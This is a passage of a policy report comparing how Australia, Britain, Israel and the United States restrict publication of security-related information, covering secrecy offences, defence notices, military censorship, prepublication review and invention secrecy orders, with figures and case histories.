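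Courts can be more lenient. Richard Boyle, a tax official who told journalists about aggressive debt collection by his office, also pleaded guilty and received a 12-month good behaviour bond in August 2025.

### Counting and cutting the offences

The raids prompted two parliamentary inquiries into press freedom, and the government later ordered a review of every federal secrecy provision. The Attorney-General's Department published the results in November 2023.

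| Type of provision | Provisions | Laws containing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offences protecting a specific kind of information | 569 | 183 |
| Duties of secrecy enforced through section 122.4 | 295 | 102 |
| General offences in Part 5.6 | 11 | 1 |

The total of 875 was about 70% higher than the 506 provisions that the Australian Law Reform Commission had found in a review published in 2010. The commission had already called that number a "plethora" and recommended criminal penalties only where disclosure was likely to harm an essential public interest.

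The department found that prosecutors used only 18 of these provisions between 1985 and late 2023, mostly in tax, social security and law enforcement cases. The rest may have deterred officials from disclosing information, or they may have had no effect.

Jake Blight, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, examined Part 5.6 separately in 2024. He found elements of the offences inconsistent with the rule of law and human rights, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Albanese Government response to secrecy review welcome, urgent reform needed*. He particularly objected to offences that depended on a document's classification. A "secret" stamp did not always satisfy the legal definition, so prosecutors would probably have to prove the danger of disclosure anyway.

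The government's plans became more ambitious over time. Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, said after the department's review that about 168 offences would lose their criminal penalties. The Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill, introduced in April 2026, would repeal or decriminalise more than 300. As the Parliamentary Library explains, it would also:

- stop treating a "secret" or "top secret" classification as enough for an offence;
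- cut the maximum sentence for outsiders under section 122.4A from five years to three, and repeal the separate offence of merely receiving or holding such material;
- require the Attorney-General's consent before prosecutors can proceed against a journalist for a secrecy offence.

The consent rule would write into law, and widen, a ministerial direction issued after the raids. Police could still arrest and charge a journalist while waiting for consent, and the rule would not protect sources like McBride. It would not have prevented either raid, because it applies to prosecutions, not search warrants. The department's review had recommended requiring whoever issues a warrant to consider the public interest in journalism, but the bill's main provisions don't include this.

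The bill would also replace section 122.4 with a new offence of improperly using or communicating government information to gain a benefit or cause harm. Ministers had in mind a former partner at the accounting firm PwC, who had allegedly passed on confidential tax plans to help clients. The new offence would cover unpaid government advisers, so a scientist on an advisory board could be bound by secrecy over work she did in that role, even without a contract. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, objected that this would expose people to prosecution merely for taking part in government consultations.

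The bill was still before Parliament in early July 2026 and debate on it had yet to resume, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026* (2026). By then Parliament had extended section 122.4, which the department had recommended letting lapse in 2024.

Parliament created new offences much faster. In November 2026 it passed a defence law that lets ministers designate security zones around bases and temporary or mobile facilities, sometimes without a public announcement. Photographing a zone, or people or objects inside it, carries up to seven years in prison, according to UA.News' *Australian parliament approves law on secret security zones*. The Senate debated the bill for only 30 minutes, according to *Pocock warns Labor, Coalition of election reckoning over rushed defence bill* in Deepcut, an independent newsletter strongly opposed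 to the bill.

### Durability without a ruling on the offence

The secrecy laws failed to keep the information unpublished in both 2019 cases. The articles remained available throughout the investigations, and the raids drew far more attention to them. A court did punish one source, McBride, under these laws, and his sentence probably deters officials more than any warrant deters editors.

The courts were never likely to strike down the offences. A journalist who wants a ruling on whether an offence is valid usually has to wait until she is prosecuted, and prosecutors can avoid a ruling by dropping the case, as they did with Oakes. If she challenges the search instead, a judge can decide the case on the wording of the warrant without ruling on the offence. Even if a court had ruled against section 79(3) in 2020, Parliament had already repealed it. The government can therefore keep a secrecy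 law of doubtful validity in force for decades if it rarely uses the law against the people most likely to challenge it.

Most of these offences do not apply to privately generated information. Section 122.4A applies to outsiders only if the information originally came from an official or contractor, and a person who writes a document herself has not stolen it. The photography ban does apply, because it covers pictures that private individuals take.

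Espionage under section 91.2 is the more serious threat to a private researcher, since it covers "information" of any kind. Suppose a chemist in Adelaide posts her nerve agent recipe online, knowing this carries a substantial risk of harm to national security. Prosecutors could argue that she was reckless and had made the recipe available to every foreign government. She might reply that Parliament meant to punish dealings with foreign powers, not publication to everyone. The High Court has not settled the point. In the meantime the police could seek a warrant for her computers, and under *Smethurst* they might keep copies of her research even if the warrant proved invalid.

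## Review before publication: British defence notices and the Israeli military censor

The Australian police raids of 2019 came too late to keep anything secret. A government can act sooner by having someone check a text before publication. British editors can ask a retired officer for advice and are free to ignore it. Israeli editors must send articles on security subjects to a military censor, who can ban them. The United States has no such office for the press, but it requires intelligence officers to promise to submit whatever they later write about their work for review.

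### A committee of officials and newspapermen

In the years before the First World War, British officials wanted to keep ship and troop movements out of the newspapers. The Official Secrets Act 1911 let them prosecute an editor after publication, but they had no power to censor the press in peacetime. A War Office official therefore opened informal talks with newspaper owners, and conferences at the Admiralty in August and October 1912 produced a joint committee, which the National Archives lists as the Admiralty, War Office and Press Committee. When a department wanted to suppress a story, it told the manager of the Press Association, the national news agency. He assembled the committee and passed its decision to the papers. The meeting was to be skipped only if a case could not wait an hour.

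The committee, whose requests became known as D-notices, is now called the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee. According to its *How the system works*, a senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the committee, four members represent government departments, and seventeen come from newspapers, broadcasters and publishers. Officials can't issue a notice unless the media members agree.

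The DSMA Committee's *The DSMA Notice System* lists five standing notices, which cover:

1. military operations, plans and capabilities;
2. nuclear and other weapon systems;
3. special forces, counter-terrorism units and intelligence agencies, including their communications and encryption;
4. sensitive sites;
5. people who work in sensitive jobs, and their families.

The notices describe these subjects only in general terms. If something more specific comes up, the committee's secretary can send editors a confidential letter. He last did so in 2024, about a possible British evacuation from Lebanon.

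### What happens when an editor calls

An editor can telephone the DSMA Committee's secretary, Geoffrey Dodds, a retired brigadier, or one of his two deputies at any hour. The secretary or deputy works out whether a notice applies, consults officials if necessary, and suggests what to leave out. They can advise only on national security, and the editor decides what to print. The committee's *What powers do the DSMA-Notice Secretary/Committee have?* states that they have no powers "except those of argument and persuasion."

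The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) include a recent example. A defence editor planned to report that American special forces aircraft were landing at RAF Fairford, and that British special forces had taken part in the American operation to seize the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The adviser had no objection to reporting the landings but advised against speculating about British involvement in the operation.

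Another journalist found that service personnel at several sensitive bases, including the Faslane submarine base, were posting their running routes on the fitness app Strava. This was compiled information, since he had found it in a public app. He already intended to leave out personal details, and the adviser asked him also to withhold anything that could help someone get into the bases, physically or electronically. The minutes don't record what he published.

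The defence notice system failed over a documentary about the 2018 nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury. A government department feared that the film would reveal classified decontamination techniques, but it considered its concerns too sensitive to explain to the DSMA secretariat, which couldn't advise the producers without knowing what to protect. The notices did not apply to the footage anyway, because it had been on the internet for more than eight years, which officials had not known.

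Ignoring the advice is not itself an offence, whereas defying the Afghan data order would have been contempt of court. But following the advice gives no immunity. In 1987 the BBC consulted the committee's secretary about a radio series on the intelligence services, and he raised no objection. The government still obtained an injunction against the series, which did not air until the following year.

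### The 1967 Chapman Pincher affair

On 21 February 1967 the *Daily Express* reported that government agencies were routinely collecting copies of private cables and telegrams sent overseas from Britain. The reporter, Chapman Pincher, later wrote books that contained many of the claims in *Spycatcher*. Colonel Leslie Lohan, the secretary of the defence notice committee, had tried to talk Pincher out of the story over lunch but had not convinced him that any notice covered it.

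Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that the newspaper had breached two D-notices. After the press protested, he appointed an inquiry under Lord Radcliffe, a retired senior judge. Radcliffe's committee concluded that the article was broadly accurate and had not breached either notice. The government rejected those findings in its own statement, which made the quarrel worse. Lohan resigned, and Wilson later admitted that the affair had been a damaging mistake.

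Wilson had treated a request as if it were a law. Editors consult the secretary because they believe he will object only to real dangers, and because a call does not commit them to anything. They have a reason not to call if the prime minister can publicly accuse an editor who hears the advice and rejects it.

### How often editors ask

The DSMA Committee (2026) counted 52 requests for advice between late October 2025 and mid-April 2026, compared with an average of 65 per six-month period over the past ten years.

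| Period | Requests | From British media | From officials | From the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–October 2024 | 54 | 24 | 22 | 8 |
| October 2024–April 2025 | 40 | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| April–October 2025 | 59 | 21 | 27 | 11 |
| October 2025–April 2026 | 52 | 19 | 17 | 16 |

The earlier rows come from the DSMA Committee's half-yearly summaries (DSMA Committee, 2024, 2025). Over the two years, British media organisations asked for advice 82 times, less than once a week. In the latest period, 14 of the 52 requests were about the notice system itself. Requests about special forces fell to 6, from 16 in the previous summary (DSMA Committee, 2025). The committee's media members said they were surprised there had not been more requests.

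Editors may know the notices well enough not to call, or they may have stopped bothering. The summaries count requests but not how often editors follow the advice, so they can't show which explanation is right. They also show that the system hardly deals with technology, since nobody in the last three periods asked about military equipment or cyber matters, the two listed topics closest to private invention.

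### Foreign publishers and people outside the press

The DSMA Committee concedes in *Does the DSMA-Notice system apply to the Internet?* that the system cannot influence overseas websites or foreign newspapers. By early 2024, large American technology companies had declined to work with the committee. These companies now carry much of what British people read, so a story can reach the public even if the committee persuades every national newspaper not to publish it.

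A voluntary agreement between British editors and the Ministry of Defence, made outside the notice system, failed for the same reason. The editors agreed not to report that Prince Harry was serving in Afghanistan, and none of them broke the agreement in the roughly ten weeks it lasted. An Australian magazine printed the story in January 2008, but few people noticed. At the end of February the American website Drudge Report picked it up, and the army brought him home.

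Scientists and companies can ask for advice too, since the secretary already takes calls from the public. He considers books if the author, the publisher or a government department asks, according to the DSMA Committee's *Are all books on DSMA-Notice subjects dealt with under the DSMA-Notice System?*. The notices are less suitable for privately generated information, because they mainly protect Britain's own forces, equipment and agencies. The first notice would probably cover an engineer's method for tracking British submarines, but none of the five clearly covers a chemist's recipe for a new nerve agent, because it would reveal nothing about British capabilities.

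A university chemist also has less reason to cooperate, because she may never deal with the ministry again. A defence correspondent will need the ministry's help with future stories, and a company that sells it equipment has a similar incentive to cooperate.

### Israel's emergency regulations

The British High Commissioner in Palestine issued the Defence (Emergency) Regulations in 1945, and Israel kept them at independence in 1948. The defence minister appoints an army officer as censor. Regulation 87 lets the censor prohibit publication of anything that "in his opinion, would be, or be likely to be or become, prejudicial" to defence, public safety or public order. Regulation 97 lets him demand to see material before publication. Publishing banned material is an offence.

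In practice, the main newspapers negotiated a more lenient arrangement. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, shared secrets with a committee of editors on condition that they did not print them. Under the committee's agreement with the defence authorities, editors submitted articles on security subjects, and a panel with members from the army, the press and the public settled disputes. In return, the censor did not use his powers under the regulations against newspapers that had signed the agreement.

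*The Israeli paradox* (2011) treats this agreement as the basis of the whole system and argues that censorship can even protect press freedom. The argument has some merit, because an editor gets a definite answer before printing. In Dawn's *Censorship in Israeli media*, a journalist recalls that submitting a story relieved him of legal responsibility for it. He also thought the system depended more on public respect for the army than on coercion. But he describes journalists who did not bother to write stories they expected the censor to ban, and counts of banned articles cannot include those stories.

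### What editors must submit

Editors decide which of their articles concern security, and the censor issues lists to guide them. On 5 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the chief censor, Colonel Netanel Kula, published an order that Ziv (2026), in *La guerra raccontata a metà*, described. Journalists had to submit anything about:

- military operations and intelligence;
- preparations for defence;
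- places in Israel that missiles had hit;
- weapons, including stocks of ammunition and interceptors, the readiness of aircraft, and the use of secret weapons;
- weaknesses in attack or defence.

The order also covered photographs and video. In one incident, an Iranian missile hit its target and fragments damaged a nearby school. The censor let journalists report the damage to the school but did not let them mention the target.

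According to Fayez (2026), in *Israel renews restrictions on war coverage*, a more detailed circular in June told journalists not to report missiles that landed at military sites or in the sea, and not to give the exact number of missiles in a volley, though they could write "dozens". These rules resemble the troopship example in *Near v. Minnesota*. A report of where a missile landed could help Iran aim the next one within hours, but it becomes much less useful once the fighting stops.

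The censor can have journalists prosecuted and can fine, suspend or close news organisations. He can also order them to take down articles they have published. Journalists and news organisations may not tell readers that he has changed or stopped a story.

Israel has enforced its censorship rules unevenly. In 1984 the authorities closed the newspaper *Hadashot* for several days for defying the censor. The independent Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2025 that it knew of no administrative or criminal proceedings for breaking the rules, but police arrested several journalists in March 2026. The nationalist television station Channel 14 repeatedly broadcast sensitive battle plans in 2025 without penalty, although security officials thought the broadcasts had done real harm.

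### The *Schnitzer* judgment

In August 1988 Aluf Benn, a journalist on the Tel Aviv weekly *Ha'ir*, wrote that the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was ineffective and would soon be replaced. The censor rejected three versions of his article and cut 32 passages from a fourth. The censor argued that the criticism would weaken the Mossad's relations with its agents and with foreign services, and that news of the replacement would draw attention to the head of the agency and endanger him.

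*Ha'ir* had not signed the editors' agreement, so the judges had to apply the 1945 regulations directly. By the time they ruled, the censor had restored eight of the passages and the newspaper had given up six.

In *Schnitzer v. The Chief Military Censor* (1989), Justice Aharon Barak of Israel's Supreme Court ordered the censor to allow the remaining eighteen. The regulation requires only that harm be "likely" in the censor's opinion, but Barak read it in light of Israel's democratic values. He held that the censor may ban a publication only if there is a "near certainty" that it will cause grave and substantial harm to security. The censor has to prove this, by clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence according to the court's abstract of the ruling. The newspaper had already agreed not to identify the head of the Mossad, so that ban stayed in place.

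The test requires about as high a probability of harm as Justice Stewart's "surely" in the Pentagon Papers case. But it does not expressly require the harm to be immediate, so it is easier to apply to the design of a weapon that a foreign government would need years to build.

The censor had accepted the near-certainty test before the hearing and still thought that criticising an official met it, so the result depends heavily on who applies the test. Few editors are able to go to court to find out whether a judge would disagree. Benn's article appeared about five months after he first submitted it.

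### How much the censor stops

The censor is exempt from Israel's freedom of information law but has voluntarily given annual figures to +972 and the Movement for Freedom of Information, a campaign group. Although +972 opposes the censorship and has to submit its own articles for review, the figures come from the censor.

| Year | Items submitted | Banned | Altered | Share banned or altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
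| 2016 | 13,396 | 247 | 2,190 | 18% |
| 2017 | 11,035 | 271 | 2,087 | 21% |
| 2023 | about 10,700 | 613 | 2,703 | 31% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

Protothema's *IDF Military censor banned nearly 300 articles last year* (2018) gives the figures in the first two rows. The 2023 counts are from +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade*, except that the number of submissions is estimated from the percentage. The 2024 figures are from +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* (2025). The 2025 figures are from the Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour* (2026), a French translation of the magazine's June 2026 article. The figures cover whole years, so there is no total yet for 2026.

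Israeli news organisations submitted about 47 items a day to the military censor in 2025, almost as many as the British secretary's total for six months. War explains much of the recent rise, because every missile strike produces dozens of reports that mention a location.

It's harder to believe that a third of the submitted items would almost certainly have done grave harm. Outlets may submit only their most sensitive work, which would raise the share. But the censor has refused to give even general categories of reasons, and one known intervention is hard to justify. In 2025 Kula reportedly removed stories about a home that the prime minister's son had bought abroad, though the purchase became public anyway.

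### "According to foreign reports"

An Israeli newspaper that the censor bars from reporting a secret itself can usually quote a foreign publication that has already reported it. Sometimes an Israeli journalist takes a story the censor won't pass and publishes it abroad or gives it to a foreign colleague, and her own newspaper then quotes the foreign report. In 2025 the chief censor at the time, Kobi Mandelblit, asked the Attorney General to investigate journalists who had allegedly passed restricted information to foreign outlets, but the Attorney General refused.

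In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor in Syria. Foreign newspapers were discussing the attack within weeks, but the censor did not let Israeli journalists report Israel's role without citing foreign reports until March 2018. Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician, told the London *Sunday Times* about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986 and spent eighteen years in prison. Israeli writers have since attributed statements about those weapons to foreign reports as well.

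Such bans let the government avoid confirming information that anyone can read in a foreign newspaper. Israel and Syria both stayed silent after the raid in Syria, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. An Israeli report based on Israeli sources would have been harder to ignore. An American court accepted similar reasoning in the Squillacote case, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a chemical formula, because anyone with a laboratory can test one without official confirmation.

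The foreign source that Israeli journalists quote can even be an enemy. On 10 March 2026 the censor stopped them from saying where two Hezbollah rockets had landed. Some quoted a Hezbollah statement that the target was a satellite station near Beit Shemesh, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *كيف تمارس إسرائيل الرقابة على تغطية صحافتها لحرب إيران؟*.

### The censor and private researchers

Regulation 87 covers the publication of "matters", whoever publishes them and wherever they come from, so it applies to privately generated information more clearly than most British and Australian secrecy offences do. In 2016 the censor told about thirty bloggers and managers of Facebook pages to submit posts on security. It has also reviewed books, mostly by former members of the security services, and in 2025 the state archives sent it 3,422 files before putting them online.

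The pro-Israel advocacy group HonestReporting points out in *The Truth About Israel's Wartime Censorship* (2026) that Israel's censorship rules apply in theory to every civilian, but are much harder to enforce against millions of social media users than against a few news organisations. A defence company would be easier to supervise because it has an office, a known set of products and a government customer.

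A chemist in Haifa would be a more difficult case for the censor. He could order her to submit a paper on nerve agents, and she would commit an offence if she published it after a ban. But he would first have to know that the paper existed, and then prove that publishing it would almost certainly cause grave harm, which is difficult if someone would still have to make the agent and use it. If she had already posted the paper on a foreign server, he could threaten her with prosecution but could not undo its publication. His officers are trained to recognise military secrets, and may not know whether an unfamiliar reaction is dangerous.

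### American officials who promise to submit their writing

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the agency's chaotic departure from Saigon. When he joined the CIA, he had promised to publish nothing about it without approval, but he did not submit the manuscript. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), without hearing oral argument. He had to hand over all his earnings from the book, roughly $140,000, and submit future manuscripts about the agency for review.

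Unlike the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case, Snepp had signed an agreement and held a position of trust, so he lost even though no one had proved that his book contained secrets.

Five former officials tried to weaken this rule in *Edgar v. Haines*, complaining that the reviewers at four agencies used vague standards, took too long and treated critics worse than supporters. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that *Snepp* controlled the case and that the review systems were reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2022. The rule has survived legal challenges for more than forty years, far longer than any American injunction against a newspaper.

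A contract requiring review before publication is less effective once a former official has broken it. In June 2020 the US government tried to stop a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser. Judge Royce Lamberth thought Bolton had probably violated his agreements, but he refused the injunction because more than 200,000 copies had already shipped and it would achieve nothing. The contract could still cost Bolton his profits, but it did not bind booksellers or people who had already read the book.

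The government can't impose such an agreement on an independent scientist, but it can offer her a job, a contract or access to classified data in return for one. An engineer who accepts a security clearance to compare her design with the navy's may have to submit her later papers on the subject, even if the ideas in them are her own. *Snepp* makes these agreements easier to enforce, though a court might hesitate to extend it to work that owed nothing to the government.

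Private individuals and companies have also accepted review without such a contract. Some American cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA before publication, and AI companies have let government experts test models before release. But volunteers can stop cooperating as soon as they disagree with the reviewer.

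## Secrecy orders on private inventions

An inventor who wants an American patent must give the patent office a full description of her invention and let officials check it for military uses before it is published. If they object, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets them order her to keep it secret. More than 6,000 such orders are in force.

### From application to order

The rules are in sections 181 to 188 of the patent statute, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. In outline, they work like this:

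1. The inventor files an application, which the patent office keeps confidential.
2. Examiners with security clearances compare it with lists of sensitive fields that the defence agencies supply. In fiscal 1979 they received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to the agencies.
3. An agency decides whether disclosure would harm national security, or merely might if the government has a property interest in the invention.
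4. If the agency asks for an order, the patent office must issue one. It withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention.
5. The order lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. There is no limit on renewals.

According to the House Committee on Government Operations, when an agency requests a secrecy order, the patent office can do little more than try to talk the agency out of it by pointing out that someone has already published the invention. An inventor can appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce, but only after asking officials to lift it and being refused.

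Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The patent office can also treat the application as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses the patent. An inventor who gives up the application must still obey the order, because it applies to the application's subject matter until the government lifts it.

Under the Act, an inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by an order and for any government use of the invention. She can apply to the agency once the patent office tells her that it would otherwise have granted a patent. If she finds the agency's offer too low, she can sue.

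The Act also restricts foreign patent applications. For six months after filing in the United States, an inventor needs a licence to apply abroad for a patent on anything she invented in the country. After that she may apply without one unless she has received a secrecy order. An inventor who applies abroad without a required licence can lose her American patent.

Yearly renewal of secrecy orders did not fully take effect until 1979. According to FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, orders last without renewal during a declared national emergency and for six months afterwards. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 formally continued until 1978. When agencies then had to justify each order, they renewed 3,300. The total had been between 4,100 and 5,100 for most of the previous twenty years, so a good many orders were probably no longer needed.

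### How many orders there are

The U.S. patent office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the office's figures. That year it issued 356 new orders and rescinded 40. It had issued 45 in fiscal 2020 and 125 in 2023. The figures don't include a reason for the increase, but the Navy and the Air Force together requested 281 of the 2024 orders.

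None of the 356 was a "John Doe" order, which is what officials call an order on an invention in which the government has no property interest. The patent office issued 76 John Doe orders between fiscal 2020 and 2024, about 11% of all new orders.

Figures for fiscal 2025 come from weaker sources. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its stated date, gives 102 new orders, 30 rescissions and 6,543 in force, figures that agree exactly with the 2024 total. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, puts the year's John Doe orders at 18. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a typical figure of about 50 orders a year from 600,000 applications, which fits 2020 much better than 2024.

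Secrecy orders vary in strictness. Of the new Defense Department orders in 2024, 145 concerned technology under export controls, 103 concerned classified material, and 102 were of a third type, which forbids disclosure to almost anyone without permission. Outsiders can't judge whether agencies choose well, because the government has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted.

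### A cipher device and a voice scrambler

George Davida learned of his secrecy order by telephone in April 1978. He had already included some of the material in a grant proposal, and his department may have mailed a technical report on the device to anyone who asked for it. The order required him to name the people who had received the material. He worried about involving his colleagues and about having to prove that he had not leaked his own work.

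The chancellor of Davida's university asked the National Science Foundation for help, and a Milwaukee newspaper broke the story. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice cancelling the order. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had been able to request it without internal review, although the material had already appeared in the open literature.

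Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received their secrecy order at about the same time. They had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that they could adapt for telephones, and several companies were interested, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The device used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over such a wide range of frequencies that only a receiver with the matching code can recover it.

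This time Inman made the decision himself. According to an internal NSA history from 1996, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research and communications security directorates both opposed an order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that so many unclassified spread spectrum systems existed that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

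Nicolai accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy, and his group hired a public relations representative. The patent office lifted the secrecy order on 11 October 1978 and granted the patent in early 1980. Inman told Congress that the NSA had given the device a fair amount of free marketing.

Both inventions used techniques that were already public, and the inventors of both complained loudly. Inman said he withdrew Davida's order because of prior publication. He explained the other withdrawal less clearly, but his own experts had made much the same argument before he requested that order. An inventor who had not complained might have waited years for someone at the NSA to notice the problem.

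### Asking cryptographers to volunteer

The NSA's larger problem was that most cryptographers published papers and never applied for patents. Inman wanted powers like those the government has over nuclear information. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes what happened.

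The group first considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected this partly because its members had no security clearances and could not tell how much secrecy was needed. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) describes the voluntary procedure the group proposed instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would return them promptly with any requested cuts and, where possible, its reasons. An author who objected could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.

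Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a respectable number for a voluntary scheme in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. It raised concerns about two and resolved them with the authors. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, especially because journals were considering papers while the agency was still reading them. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the system had failed.

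Its record is weak evidence of whether it could have stopped something dangerous, since nobody is known to have refused a serious request. Wallerstein also doubted that other sciences could copy it easily. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the agency reading their papers understood the subject as well as they did.

Research grants gave the government more control. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation funded Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, on condition that he let it review any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days. MIT, where his colleague Ronald Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant. These conditions could not bind researchers who took no federal money.

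### How other countries do it

Most countries with large arms industries have a similar law.

| Country | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Compensation | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Disclosure would harm national security | Defence agency; the patent office must comply | One year, renewable without limit | For damage and government use | Secretary of Commerce; courts for compensation |
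| Britain (Patents Act 1977, ss. 22–23) | Publication might harm national security or public safety | Head of the patent office, then a minister | No maximum; review within nine months of filing, then yearly | For government use; discretionary payment for hardship | None to the Patents Court; judicial review only |
| Germany (Patent Act, §§ 50–56) | The invention is a state secret | Patent office, after hearing the defence ministry | While the need lasts; yearly review | For loss of peaceful uses that the owner can't reasonably bear | Federal Patent Court |
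| France (Intellectual Property Code, L. 612-8 to L. 612-10) | The defence ministry asks for secrecy | Government, at the defence ministry's request | Up to five months automatically, then one year, renewable | For damage from an extended ban | A civil court sets the payment; administrative courts can review the ban |
| Israel (Patents Law 1967) | An order is necessary for defence | Defence minister, after consulting the justice minister | No fixed maximum | For state use, with a committee to settle disputes | High Court of Justice |
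| India (Patents Act 1970, ss. 35–42) | The invention is relevant to defence | Head of the patent office, then the central government | No maximum; review every six months | For government use; discretionary payment for hardship | None under the Act |

Germany treats inventors best on paper. A specialised court can check whether the patent office was right to treat an invention as a state secret, and an applicant who hears nothing for four months can normally assume she is free to publish. India's Act is the least favourable to inventors. It states that no court may question a secrecy direction, although inventors could still try the constitutional courts, whose powers an ordinary statute can't remove.

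In France, every patent application is secret at first. The inventor may not disclose or freely exploit the invention until she receives permission or five months pass, which gives the defence ministry time to read the application before disclosure or use could cause harm. The restriction also applies to thousands of inventors whose work has no military use.

Britain's law allows secrecy orders on the broadest grounds. A chemist who tried to patent a nerve agent there could receive an order because her recipe endangered the public, even if no foreign state would want it. Danger to the public alone would not justify an order in Germany.

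Germany and China can also grant secret patents, which give the owner legal title while the text stays secret. American and British inventors have to wait for a patent until the secrecy order is lifted. Under a 1960 NATO agreement, members protect the secrecy of one another's defence inventions, and nine of the American orders in 2024 were of foreign origin.

### Why few inventors fight

In the 1979 figures, 200 of the 243 new orders covered applications that already carried classification markings when filed. The applicants were mostly officials and contractors who had accepted secrecy long before. A contractor can often keep selling the invention to the government, so it loses little under the order. That leaves only a few dozen people a year with much reason to sue, and each would need to hire a lawyer to argue about an invention they are not allowed to describe in public.

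The promise of payment explains less than one might expect. The House Committee on Government Operations found that, of the 29 claims made to the Defense Department, the department had denied ten and settled eight, about six were still pending, and five were in court.

Large companies did best at getting compensation. In 1961 the military departments paid International Telephone and Telegraph $1 million for past claims over a radar invention, plus licence fees of up to $300,000 a year. In 1977 General Electric received $400,000 over another radar invention and $875,000 for a licence. Both applications had been under secrecy orders from 1941 to 1945, so the companies waited decades for payment. Most of the money was for the use of the inventions rather than for the secrecy orders.

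An inventor had a weaker claim to compensation if the government suppressed her design but never used it. Defence agencies argued that if the government was the only likely buyer, the order had cost her nothing. She could hardly prove otherwise, since the order stopped her from asking possible buyers what they would pay.

David Pelton Moore, an inventor who spoke to the committee, had developed an explosive with a rubber binder. The United Mine Workers had agreed to consider financing its production when the government issued a secrecy order on the invention in 1956. The order lasted only about a year, but he said it ended the union's interest. He later sued the government, alleging that it had used his invention in rocket fuel, but made no claim for the order itself.

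Courts have been fairly open to inventors who do sue for money. In 1958, an appeals court in New York let Otto Halpern seek compensation while his secrecy order was still in force, and thought a judge could hold the trial in private. But an inventor who sues for compensation accepts that the government may keep the invention secret and disputes only the payment.

An inventor who challenged the order itself on free-speech grounds would have a good chance of winning. A secrecy order meets none of the conditions that the Supreme Court set for film licensing, such as prompt review by a judge. The government's best reply is that the inventor asked for a valuable monopoly and must accept the conditions attached to it. That reply is less convincing because she cannot regain her freedom to speak by withdrawing her application.

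By 1980, nobody had tested the constitutionality of US secrecy orders in court, and no defendant could have, because prosecutors had never charged anyone with breaking one. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two engineers in Michigan, raised constitutional claims in a 2014 lawsuit over a system for protecting aircraft from missiles. They settled with the government, reportedly for $63,000, before a final ruling.

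### What wartime orders did

The best evidence on whether secrecy orders work comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,200 of them, or one for roughly every 25 applications. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the fact that the government lifted nearly all the wartime orders on 30 November 1945, when an invention from 1941 had been secret for years and a similar one from 1945 for only months.

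Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose inventions stayed secret. For comparison, he used about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not restricted, as well as ordinary patents of the same type and year.

To test whether the orders had kept the inventions secret, he tracked new technical words. He found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He counted how often they occurred in the text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, the words from secret patents were no more common than the other new words. Once the orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed high. In the books, there was no such jump for words from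 patents that officials had considered but not restricted.

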